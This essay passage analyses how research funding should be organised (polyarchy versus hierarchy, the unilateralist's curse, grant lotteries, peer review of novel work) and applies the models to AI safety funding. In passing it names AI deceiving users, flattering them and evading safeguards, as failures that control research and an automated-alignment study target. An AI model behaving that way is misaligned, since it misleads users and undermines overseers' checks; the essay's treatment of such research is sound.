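| Who has to approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net value if a bad project loses $1 million | If it loses $5 million | If it loses $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
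| The only funder | 60% | 20% | $104 million | $40 million | −$200 million |
| Any of three | 94% | 49% | $148 million | −$8 million | −$594 million |
| Two of three | 65% | 10% | $121 million | $88 million | −$37 million |
| All three | 22% | 1% | $43 million | $40 million | $30 million |

When a bad project wastes only its grant, the best rule is to fund any project that at least one funder approves, because the extra good projects are worth far more than the wasted grants. When each bad project loses $5 million, that rule does worse than funding nothing, and a majority vote is best. When each loses $20 million, only requiring unanimity avoids a loss. A majority vote is better than a single funder in all three cases because it accepts more good projects and fewer bad ones.

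Reviewing also costs money, as Sah and Stiglitz emphasized. If applicants approach the three funders in turn and stop once one accepts, the 100 proposals need about 226 reviews. A committee whose members all read every proposal needs 300. A hierarchy needs about 138, because most proposals fail at the first stage.

These figures assume that the funders make their mistakes independently. If the three instead share one judgment half the time, perhaps because they consult the same adviser, and judge separately otherwise, the proportion accepted by at least one funder falls to 77% for good projects and 34% for bad ones. Good projects that one funder wrongly rejects are less likely to be accepted by another, but bad projects also get fewer separate chances. A majority vote now accepts fewer good projects (62%) and more bad ones (15%), because three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent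 to only 1.5 independent ones.

### When the money runs out

The table assumes that the funders can pay for everything they approve, which means about 58 grants if any of the three can approve a project and about 21 under a majority vote. Suppose instead that the field can afford only 20 grants and gives them to approved proposals in the order they arrive. Each bad grant then uses money that could have gone to another project. When any of the three funders can approve a project, only 32% of approved proposals are good, so six or seven of the 20 grants go to good projects. That number would be about nine if a single funder made all the decisions, and about twelve under a majority vote. If approval had to be unanimous, the funders would approve only five proposals and leave most of the money unspent.

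This comparison is unfair to the independent funders because they would notice that they were approving more projects than they could pay for. Sah and Stiglitz also considered systems that must all choose the same number of projects. Deciders in a polyarchy then have to be stricter than those in a hierarchy, and the better system is the one that accepts more good projects.

Being stricter can have a large effect. Suppose funders score proposals, and the scores of good and bad proposals follow bell curves 1.1 standard deviations apart, which fits acceptance rates of 0.6 for good proposals and 0.2 for bad ones. If the funders in each system set their bar so that 20 proposals pass, three funders who can each approve alone pick 11.4 good projects on average. Three funders pick 12.5 by majority vote and 12.0 if they must be unanimous, while a single funder picks 9.7. Independent funders with limited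 budgets therefore lose little by not voting, as long as each becomes selective enough. Separate budgets encourage this, because a funder with seven grants to make will look for the seven best proposals it receives.

### Applicants who try the next funder

A second funder can correct the first one's mistaken rejection only if the applicant applies to it. If everyone gave up after one rejection, three funders would accept 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, just as one does. More funders also encourage more people to apply. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that a hierarchy accepts fewer projects, so it has to offer larger rewards to get the same effort from the people who develop projects.

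When applicants do keep trying, each later funder sees a worse pool of proposals. In the example, a proposal that the first funder accepts has a 43% chance of being good. If the first funder rejects it and the second accepts it, the chance is 27%. If the first two reject it and the third accepts it, the chance is 16%, which is lower than the 20% chance for a proposal that nobody has read. The third funder should still pay if a bad project loses only its $1 million grant, because a 9% chance of success is then enough to break even. If a bad project loses $5 million, the break-even chance is 33%, so the second and third funders should both refuse.

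A funder that can't tell which proposals others have already rejected should set a higher bar for every proposal, as Sah and Stiglitz showed for firms that receive one another's rejected projects. They thought this might explain why firms often require an expected return above 20% when their actual returns are much lower. If funders label the proposals they reject, others can be strict with those and more generous with new ones, though labeling has a drawback.

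A worse pool of projects favors the hierarchy if deciders' error rates stay the same, but it can favor the polyarchy if deciders respond by raising their bars. Sah and Stiglitz worked out a case in which gains and losses were equal and deciders chose their own bars. The polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. In a poor pool, deciders set a high bar and reject many good projects along with the bad, so a second chance at approval becomes more valuable.

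Funders can also overreact to another funder's rejection. In *Transcript of Twitter discussion on EA from June 2022*, a contributor warned donors that a project may lack money because others judged it harmful, and advised them to find out what other grantmakers don't fund and why. The reason affects how much a rejection should count. In the example, one rejection on the merits lowers a proposal's chance of being good from 20% to 11%. But if funders turn away half of all proposals for unrelated reasons, such as an empty budget, one rejection lowers it only to 16%. If every funder treated the first rejection as final, a field with three funders would behave as if it had one, because only the first funder's judgment would count.

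### The unilateralist's curse

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the case of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a few rabbits from England in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits earlier but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

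In their model, an action has a true value $V$ for the common good, and each of $N$ people estimates it with a random error. They all want to help, and each acts if her own estimate is positive. If $F(d)$ is the probability that an error is no greater than $d$, the chance that at least one person takes a harmful action is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

Suppose the funders' errors follow a bell curve and a project's true value is one standard deviation below zero. One funder would approve the project 16% of the time. With four funders, the chance that at least one approves it is 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. As the number of funders grows, the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's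 Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winning bidder may have paid too much.

The calculation is the same as for bad projects in a polyarchy. In Bostrom and colleagues' cases, though, the consequences may be irreversible and also fall on the people who decided against acting.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council as one example, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. In the earlier funding example, three funders who must all agree would reject 78% of the good projects.

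### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias, and described several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for funders to share their data and reasoning before any of them acts. But this takes time, the funders may not know who else is considering the project, and they may still disagree afterward. Sometimes sharing the information is the danger, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a recipe for a virus.

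A funder can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It can suppose that all the others have decided against the project, and approve only if it would still do so knowing that. This amounts to setting a higher bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar when true values and errors both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone funder should approve any project with a positive estimate. Two funders should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. With four funders, the higher bar reduces the chance of funding the harmful project described above from 50% to 9%, while the chance of funding an equally beneficial one falls only from over 99% to 94%. However, each funder needs to know roughly how many others there are, and the others have to follow the same rule.

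The last remedy is to change who decides, without changing anyone's opinion. A group could let one member decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. That would remove the bias toward action but leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes, as happens with a single allocator. With five funders, the harmful project gets money 58% of the time if any of them can approve it, 16% if one decides for all, and 3% if they decide by majority vote. When a vote is impractical, each funder can try to predict its result and act on that. Groups can also agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety at the Asilomar conference the following February.

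The curse is therefore a reason for funders to coordinate on dangerous projects, which they can do without merging. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, similarly favors a few large funders that share information.

### Projects that fail and projects that do damage

Most unsuccessful research only wastes money, but some does net harm. In the comments on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022), Stefan Schubert warned that having more separate grantmakers could mean more money for such projects, though he thought the risk probably varied with the field and the type of project. A reply added that this risk has to be weighed against the good projects a centralized system would miss, and that it isn't obvious which problem is larger.

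The earlier example gives a sense of where the balance lies. Suppose that most bad projects lose their $1 million grant and a few do damage worth $20 million, and that funders find both kinds equally hard to recognize. If any funder can approve a project alone, the best number of funders depends on how common the damaging ones are:

| Share of bad projects that do damage | Best number of funders |
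|---|---|
| Below 5% | 3 |
| 5% to 14% | 2 |
| 14% to 34% | 1 |
| Above 34% | None should approve projects alone |

A fourth funder never helps in this example, even when no project does damage. So few good projects remain after the first three funders that the bad ones a fourth would accept cost slightly more than the good ones are worth. The useful number of funders would be higher if good projects were rarer but worth $100 million each.

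A field could let each funder approve ordinary projects on its own and require a vote on the few that might do damage. A funder would then need to object to another funder's project only if it expected harm, not if it merely thought the project useless. This depends on funders recognizing which projects are risky, and the most optimistic funder may be the least likely to do so.

Bostrom and colleagues also discussed the objection that mavericks and dissidents who ignored their contemporaries started much of what people now regard as progress, so a habit of deferring to the majority might have done more harm than good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this point. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to what is best if other pressures already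 discourage it. This may be true of grantmaking if funders drift toward familiar approaches, as March expected organizations to do. Adding funders would then correct an existing bias in ordinary research, but it would still be dangerous where one project could do great harm.

### Several deciders in one organization

An organization can adopt any of these rules internally. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process that favors projects at least one adviser is excited about over those every adviser likes. This resembles a polyarchy within one fund. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, "regrantors" at the online funding platform Manifund choose grants independently, but Manifund reserves the right to veto their choices, which adds a hierarchical check.

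Most fields with several foundations are also mixtures, because each foundation has its own internal approvals. If three foundations each require two officers to agree, and the officers judge as well as the funders in the earlier example, the field accepts 74% of good projects and 12% of bad ones. Both rates are better than those of one officer deciding alone. A single committee of the same six officers that required three approvals would do better still, accepting 82% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. These results fit the conclusion of *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

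Sah and Stiglitz called it misleading to argue that a single organization can never do worse than several, because it can always copy them. A director with the right to overrule a program officer will feel obliged to do so when a grant looks like a mistake, and will have to collect information to know when to step in. The officers are as independent as separate funders only if the director has firmly committed not to intervene.

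*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) concludes that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralized, because capable directors tend to appoint capable people throughout the organization and poor directors tend to appoint poor judges. If separate funders each choose their own successors, the field is less likely to have only excellent grantmakers or only bad ones.

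## Whether one funder can plan for variety

A director who firmly promises never to overrule the program officers gets variety by giving up control. A funder can also try to plan for variety, such as by setting money aside for unpopular approaches or choosing some winners by lottery. Wu and O'Connor argued for such planning in detail. They wrote about funding bodies in general and didn't claim that a field should have only one, but several of their reasons favor a single funder.

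### The case for a central funder

Researchers who choose for themselves explore too little, because of the free-rider problem that Kummerfeld and Zollman described. A field can also explore too much, since every grant to a poor approach uses money that a better one needed. In decision theory, one good rule for a lone gambler balancing the two is to usually play the slot machine that looks best, try another with a small probability, and lower that probability as results come in. Wu and O'Connor pointed out that a scientific community could follow the same rule if its members coordinated perfectly. Every laboratory could spend a little of its time on unpromising options, or a few laboratories could work only on those. The field would then test unusual approaches even if nobody believed in them.

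The models contain other ways to increase exploration, but Wu and O'Connor rejected most of them as policies. Limiting communication would mean holding fewer conferences or publishing journals more slowly. It would break the norm that scientists share their results and slow down work on easy problems that don't benefit from such limits. Stubbornness and confirmation bias are hard to adjust, and too much of either can permanently split a field. In some models, a community explores for longer because a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalized one, but that benefit doesn't justify preserving an injustice. Wu and O'Connor did support recruiting researchers from more varied backgrounds and requiring companies to share their findings.

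A funder can increase exploration more directly by giving most of its money to the approaches that look best, reserving smaller amounts for the others, and adjusting the reserve to suit the problem. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants a year. Grants to approach A succeed 55% of the time, and grants to a new approach B succeed either 65% or 45% of the time. The funder reserves ten grants a year for B and learns after five years which figure is right. If B is worse, the funder has had five fewer successes than if it had funded only A. If B is better, it has had five more, and it gains another ten in every later year by moving all its grants to B. Over twenty years in total, the reserve is worthwhile if B has more than about a 3% chance of being better. Over six years, the chance has to be above 25%.

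A central funder can also keep track of the whole field. Results from obscure laboratories often fail to reach the people who could use them, but a funder that reads every grantee's reports can see which options nobody has tested. It can give long grants to a laboratory that continues to pursue an unpopular approach, which matters where equipment and training make it hard to switch approaches. Wu and O'Connor noted that coordination is easier in disciplines with one or a few dominant funders. Elsewhere, funders would have to agree on a plan, or each would have to look at what the others support and fund something different. No such plan covers all research, because businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States.

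Having fewer funders also saves applicants' time. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin 2018) describes a survey of scientists who applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. On average, they spent 38 days on a new proposal and 28 days revising a rejected one. The round took applicants about 550 working years, time worth 14% of the council's budget. In the earlier example with three funders, 100 projects led to 226 applications. If adapting a proposal for the next funder takes as long as revising a rejected one, those applicants would spend nearly twice as many days writing as with a single funder.

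Wu and O'Connor also doubted that a funder with complete control over the money would always know how to divide it, because scientists often disagree about what the evidence shows and which theories are promising. They suggested lotteries for such cases. The problem is especially serious in preparadigmatic fields.

### What a center cannot know

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argued that no central authority could coordinate research as well as researchers do by themselves. He compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. The helpers would fit few pieces together if each took a share and worked alone. They do better working in sight of one another, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can look for the next one it makes possible. An organizer who told the helpers which pieces to try would limit the group to what one person could notice. Scientists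 adjust to one another in the same way, by reading published results and choosing the problems they are best able to solve.

Everyone can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, so the helpers can't be misled by an unlucky result, as Zollman's simulated researchers can. Polanyi thought that science has common standards because each scientist can judge work in neighboring specialties, and these overlaps connect all of science. But in a preparadigmatic field, the schools may read one another's work and still disagree about which pieces fit.

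Polanyi's evidence came from an attempt at planning that he took part in. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on government money for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Committees of leading scientists drew up the lists. Polanyi found the chemistry list vague and trivial, and the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, who had signed the request, called the reports "rather disappointing". The society sent universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, which seem to have had almost no effect. The chemists had asked for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry there.

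He concluded that a central authority can't improve on the way new fields emerge spontaneously. The episode is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the committees had no money to offer and universities could ignore them. But eminent scientists did find it hard to name the subjects their own field was neglecting, and a funder with a reserve for neglected approaches would have the same difficulty.

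Polanyi wrote that it makes no difference whether few or many sources provide research money, as long as every grant follows scientific opinion. He objected to a central authority choosing research subjects, so a single funder that backed the most promising scientists and let them choose their own problems would have satisfied him. But if all funders followed scientific opinion, they would make the same mistakes when that opinion was wrong.

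Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, drew on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to criticize planning on different grounds. He challenged the assumption that we can predict the content of future research reasonably well, which he named the "projection postulate". Kitcher and Strevens need this assumption because a planner can't calculate the best split without knowing each approach's chance of success. Weisberg and Muldoon need it because their researchers all explore one landscape, which assumes that the field's current paradigm is correct. Shaw exempted Zollman's model, in which researchers learn the success rates by testing.

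Feyerabend argued mainly that nobody knows what an idea is worth until someone has pursued it, and scientists often revive ideas that their predecessors abandoned. A result may also turn out to be useful in a field that doesn't exist yet. In 1910, research on the radiation that hot bodies emit counted as work on quantum theory, and today it is also part of the basis of climate science. If a funder ranks two approaches by what they will probably achieve in ten years, the ranking might be reversed after fifty, and nobody can predict that far ahead. The funder therefore has a good reason to use the ten-year ranking only if the field needs an answer within ten years.

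Shaw allowed exceptions for urgent problems and for research within an established paradigm, where past work gives some idea of what to expect. Only the exception for urgency can apply to a field that does not yet have a paradigm. As an example of central planning that reduced variety, Shaw cited the Human Brain Project, a large European research program that funded a specific style of computational work, and many other approaches to the mind and brain lost funding.

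This criticism only slightly weakens the case for a central funder when the rival approaches are known. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two approaches, a funder with no idea which approach was better lost only three percentage points by splitting the researchers evenly. Reserving money for unpromising approaches also protects against bad predictions. But a funder can't reserve money for an approach it has never thought of, or for one it considers too strange to be an option. Overlooking an approach can therefore do much more harm than misjudging how much support each known approach should get.

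### How reviewers treat unusual work

Central funders usually depend on reviewers to find unusual approaches worth supporting. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested how reviewers respond to novelty in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

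A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Reviewers also scored proposals close to their own expertise 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the penalty for novelty was about as large. Boudreau and colleagues thought that experts notice more faults in familiar work and misunderstand work outside the established paradigm. They couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

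If the low scores are mistakes, a larger panel makes the problem worse. Suppose a novel proposal deserves a score half a point above the funding line, but every reviewer takes off one point because it is strange. Individual scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as in the experiment. A single reviewer would put the proposal above the line 38% of the time. Because averaging reduces the chance variation, the average of ten reviewers would do so only 18% of the time, and the average of thirty only 5%.

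Luck has a large effect on the decisions of ordinary grant panels. Avin described an analysis of 2,705 proposals submitted to the Australian council in 2009, each scored by a panel of seven, nine or eleven reviewers. The analysts simulated other possible panels by repeatedly resampling each panel's scores. Across the simulations, 61% of the proposals always fell below the funding line, 9% were always above it, and 29% could go either way. Peer review therefore already works somewhat like a lottery for about three proposals in ten, though not a fair one if reviewers all mark down the same kind of work.

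Reviewers may also penalize risk, which isn't the same as novelty, because a new idea can be almost certain to work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant cycles at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, between 1980 and 2015. They used the publications from a grant's first cycle to measure how risky the research was, and then checked how often the grant won renewal. The riskiest tenth of grants did worse than the safest tenth on all four of their measures:

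| What counted as risky | Renewal rate compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Extremely good or bad results | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disrupting earlier work in the field | 11.1 points lower |
| Moving away from one's own earlier research | 6.9 points lower |
| Moving away from what colleagues were studying | 4.0 points lower |

Novel NIH grants were renewed more often. This seems to conflict with Boudreau and colleagues' result, but the NIH data include only projects that had already won one grant, and the most novel proposals may have been rejected before that point.

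Some penalty for risk is reasonable, because a funder should turn down risky projects that would yield too little even if they succeeded. But when risky grants were renewed, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt took this as a sign that the penalty is too large. Their study is observational, and they assume that a project that was risky in its first cycle stays risky.

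### Long grants that tolerate failure

A funder can avoid judging unusual projects by choosing researchers and letting them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US nonprofit, does this in biomedicine. According to MIT News, it supports its investigators for five years, often renews the support, and urges them to take risks. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, define what the researcher has to deliver, and are hard to renew after a failure.

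*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares how the work of HHMI investigators and NIH-funded scientists with similar records changed over time. It gives more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI investigators. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

HHMI chose its investigators because it expected them to do well, and the weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the scientists' records. The blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and noted that HHMI funds a narrow elite. Azoulay has also said it isn't clear how well the model would work on a larger scale.

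A single allocator could offer HHMI's terms with part of its budget. But Azoulay and colleagues could make their comparison only because biomedicine had two large funders with different rules. A single allocator would have to try different rules on purpose to learn which worked, because if it used one set of rules for everyone, it would have nothing to compare them with.

### What lottery trials have measured

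The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for some of its grants since 2013. According to *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and a second New Zealand program adopted lotteries in 2017, and all three wanted to encourage novel ideas. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, followed in 2022, mainly to make its decisions simpler and more transparent. The Academy's reviewers reject applications below a quality threshold, and the Academy then chooses among the rest at random. In the 2025–26 round, it received over 1,200 applications and made 244 awards of up to £10,000 each.

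A lottery also lets researchers measure what a grant achieves, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the New Zealand draw this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared the output of winners and losers. The design avoids the usual problem that funders give money to people who would have done well anyway. It can't show whether a lottery chooses better projects than peer review, because everyone in the draw had passed the same review.

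In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond found that more researchers applied after the British Academy began awarding grants partly by lottery, with the largest increase among Asian and British Asian researchers. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that scholars from ethnic minorities were also winning more of the awards. Wu and O'Connor expected people from different backgrounds to bring different hypotheses, so these changes may increase the variety of research, but the figures so far don't show how varied the winning projects were.

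An increase in applications can be a good or a bad sign, and a funder can't tell which from the number alone. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, explained that weaker applicants have more reason to apply when the outcome depends more on chance. The number would also rise if good researchers who had expected unfair treatment started to apply.

Carnehl and colleagues also described a case in which a lottery is part of the best way to award a grant, for a reason unrelated to variety. Suppose a funder has one grant to give, checking an application is expensive, and applicants know how good their own projects are. The funder sets a high threshold and asks applicants to rate their projects. If any applicant claims a rating above the threshold, the funder checks the highest claim and awards the grant if it is true. If nobody does, the funder picks a winner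 at random without checking any applications. Applicants gain nothing by exaggerating, because the funder checks any claim that would win outright. The lottery saves the expense of comparing applications when none stands out.

### Varied grants and independent judgment

A single funder can use any of these devices to make its grants more varied. But grants can be varied even when one person's judgment lies behind all of them, and a mistake in that judgment can then exclude an approach from the whole field. Who makes the decision depends on the device:

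| Device | Who decides whether an unpopular approach gets money | What the field gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved budget | The director who lists the approaches worth testing | Varied grants, but still one judgment |
| Partial lottery | The reviewers who screen proposals, and then chance | Varied grants, but no additional judgment |
| Long grants to researchers | The researchers, once the funder has chosen them | Independent choices of project, but one judgment about people |
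| Officers with their own budgets | Each officer | Independent judgments, if the officers think differently and nobody overrules them |

A reserve can guarantee money for an approach that few researchers propose, as long as the director knows the approach exists. The director also has to decide how large the reserve should be, and the number of applications can be a poor guide. The European Research Council divides its budget among fields in proportion to how much money applicants request. Carnehl and colleagues explained that fields where reviewers are less predictable attract more applicants, so they receive more money, which attracts still more applicants. In a field where applicants could predict the outcome perfectly, those who expected to fail wouldn't apply. The field's budget would then shrink, more people would expect to fail, and eventually nobody would apply. A fixed amount would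 protect a small approach from losing its money this way.

A lottery can fund an approach the director has never thought of, provided the reviewers don't reject it before the draw. But it distributes grants in roughly the same proportions as the applications. Suppose 100 proposals pass the screening, 95 for approach A and five for approach B, and the funder draws ten winners. B has a 58% chance of getting nothing. The funder could give B's proposals extra tickets, but it would have to know about B to do so, just as it would with a reserve.

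People who favor lotteries disagree about how much reviewers' judgment should count. Shaw would reject only the obvious cranks and give everyone else an equal chance. Wu and O'Connor suggested a weighted lottery, in which the approaches that reviewers prefer have a higher chance of winning. Equal chances protect unpopular work better but make no use of what reviewers know. A lottery also makes continuous support unlikely. If 19% of applicants win each draw, a project has less than a 4% chance of winning twice in a row. Shaw therefore suggested continuing established programs through a separate system of ordinary peer review.

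Officers with their own budgets come closest to independent funders. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that supports high-risk energy research, program directors can choose a proposal even if reviewers gave others higher average scores. This is useful because an average hides disagreement. A proposal with scores of 9, 9, 3 and 3 has the same average as one with four scores of 6, but only the first has strong supporters. An officer who agrees with those supporters can fund it.

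Giving officers this freedom gives an applicant more than one chance only if several officers can fund the same kinds of proposal. If each officer covers a different subject, one officer's mistake is final, as it would be with a single funder. The director also has to hire people who don't all think alike. Suppose an unusual approach has a one in five chance of convincing each officer. At least one of five officers who judge independently would fund it 67% of the time. If they share one judgment half the time, perhaps because they all trained with the director, this falls to 44%. The officers would also accept more bad projects, just as separate funders would.

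One organization can also keep teams apart for a limited time. Wu and O'Connor gave the example of the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole. Four teams worked on the image separately, using different methods, and compared their results only at the end. Because their images were similar, they could be more confident that the result was not a mistake that had spread from one team to another. A funder could have two panels review the same proposals separately and give each panel half the money to award. If the panels compared notes only after making their grants, neither could talk the other out of an unusual choice.

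None of these devices helps if the funder leaves the field. Suppose that every funder has a 5% chance of leaving each year. A single funder would have a 40% chance of leaving within ten years, and its reserves, lotteries and officers' budgets would disappear with it. If five equal funders provided the same total and decided independently whether to leave, the field would lose the same amount of money on average, but the chance that all five would leave within ten years would be only 1%.

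## What the models imply for AI safety research

In 2025, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November) made about 72% of philanthropic grants for AI safety by dollar value. It gives mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million, almost seven times those of the next largest funder.

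| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its own staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Staff who advise large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Twelve part-time advisers |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own staff |
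| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | About one full-time person |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Its own staff |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Staff who pool gifts from over a dozen donors |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Fifteen part-time evaluators |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Staff and individual "regrantors" |

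The totals depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. That figure would make Coefficient's share 69%. SFF's total is slightly too high because only about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*.

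If the funders' plans for 2026 hold, Coefficient's share will be about 54%. One measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, which gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. It was 1.8 in 2025 and would be 3.0 in 2026, or 2.4 without the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, is more than the other funders in the table gave in total in 2025.

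Companies and governments also pay for this research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Several companies and foundations contribute to the fund. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK. AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is harder to establish. A rough estimate for 2023, based on staff numbers and salaries, is that four companies together spent between $19 million and $54 million. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that so few people work on safety that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

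### How many people work on each approach

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical research at AI safety organizations, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are uncertain because many academics do relevant work without calling it AI safety. For example, the count used here lists ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a researcher at the center estimated eighteen.

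| Approach | What researchers try to do | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model produces its answers | About 120 |
| Evaluations | Test what models can do and how they behave | About 100 |
| Language model safety | Make current language models behave better | About 80 |
| AI control | Prevent harm even if a model tries to evade its safeguards | About 11 |
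| Agent foundations | Develop a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | About 8 |

This table assigns each organization to one approach, so it misses people who work on several, and it leaves out about 200 people at organizations with mixed programs. It still shows that philanthropists don't control the whole field. Anthropic employed about a third of the interpretability researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute employed about half of those working on evaluations.

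Competition for credit is an unreliable way to divide so few people, because in small fields the favored approach isn't crowded enough for anyone to gain by leaving it. The field size at which this changes depends on how hard the problem is. In the earlier example, if each researcher on the right approach had a 1% chance of finding the answer instead of 20%, someone should start on the less likely approach, B, once the field had 86 people, but credit wouldn't draw anyone there until the field had about 200. A specialty the size of interpretability falls between those numbers. Its problems are less well defined than the one in the example, but a funder shouldn't assume that researchers will spread out by themselves.

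### Whether the field agrees on what success is

AI safety has some agreed tests, but researchers disagree about what those tests show about future systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguished "crisp" tasks, where experts can check an answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, but deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a powerful system is safe is a fuzzy one, because nobody can safely test the system by putting it in a position to cause a catastrophe.

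Researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues warned that most alignment research at a given moment could be wrong without the field being able to tell. They also listed choosing between research directions, which is part of a grantmaker's job, among the fuzzy tasks that people supervise badly.

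Other parts of the field look more like established science. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built with the model Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattering users, and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Advice from experienced human researchers did not improve the agents' performance. The agents could make this progress because each failure had a test that produced a score.

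Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a similar change from the funder's side. By early 2025, its technical safety team thought that money and talent, rather than useful research paradigms, had become the main shortage. The team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well, according to the letter.

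The field is therefore only partly preparadigmatic. Researchers who measure known failures can agree on which of two methods works better. The field has no comparable way to decide between, say, interpretability and agent foundations, because they aim to produce different kinds of evidence. A funder can rely on ordinary peer review much more for comparing such methods than for choosing between research agendas.

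### What slow feedback means for communication

Some conditions that favor sparse communication hold in AI safety research. Many of the groups are small, and a single result is weak evidence about which approach is best. But sparse networks need time, and Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Crisp tests also already let a good method spread quickly, and researchers would lose that benefit if they hid results from one another.

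A deeper mismatch with Zollman's model is that his researchers learn the truth about a treatment if enough of them keep testing it, while alignment researchers may never get a decisive test before the system is in use. If their assumption about how their experiments relate to future systems is wrong, more years of the same experiments can't correct it. Someone has to fund other researchers to question that assumption.

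Funders that hold firmly to different priorities can keep research diverse without restricting communication. SFF's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, favors measures to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic supports work on cooperation between AI systems and on their welfare, and Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe.

### How independent the funders are

The funders share people, grantees and donors. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on Schmidt's advisory board, as does Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025. The head of another fund evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons.

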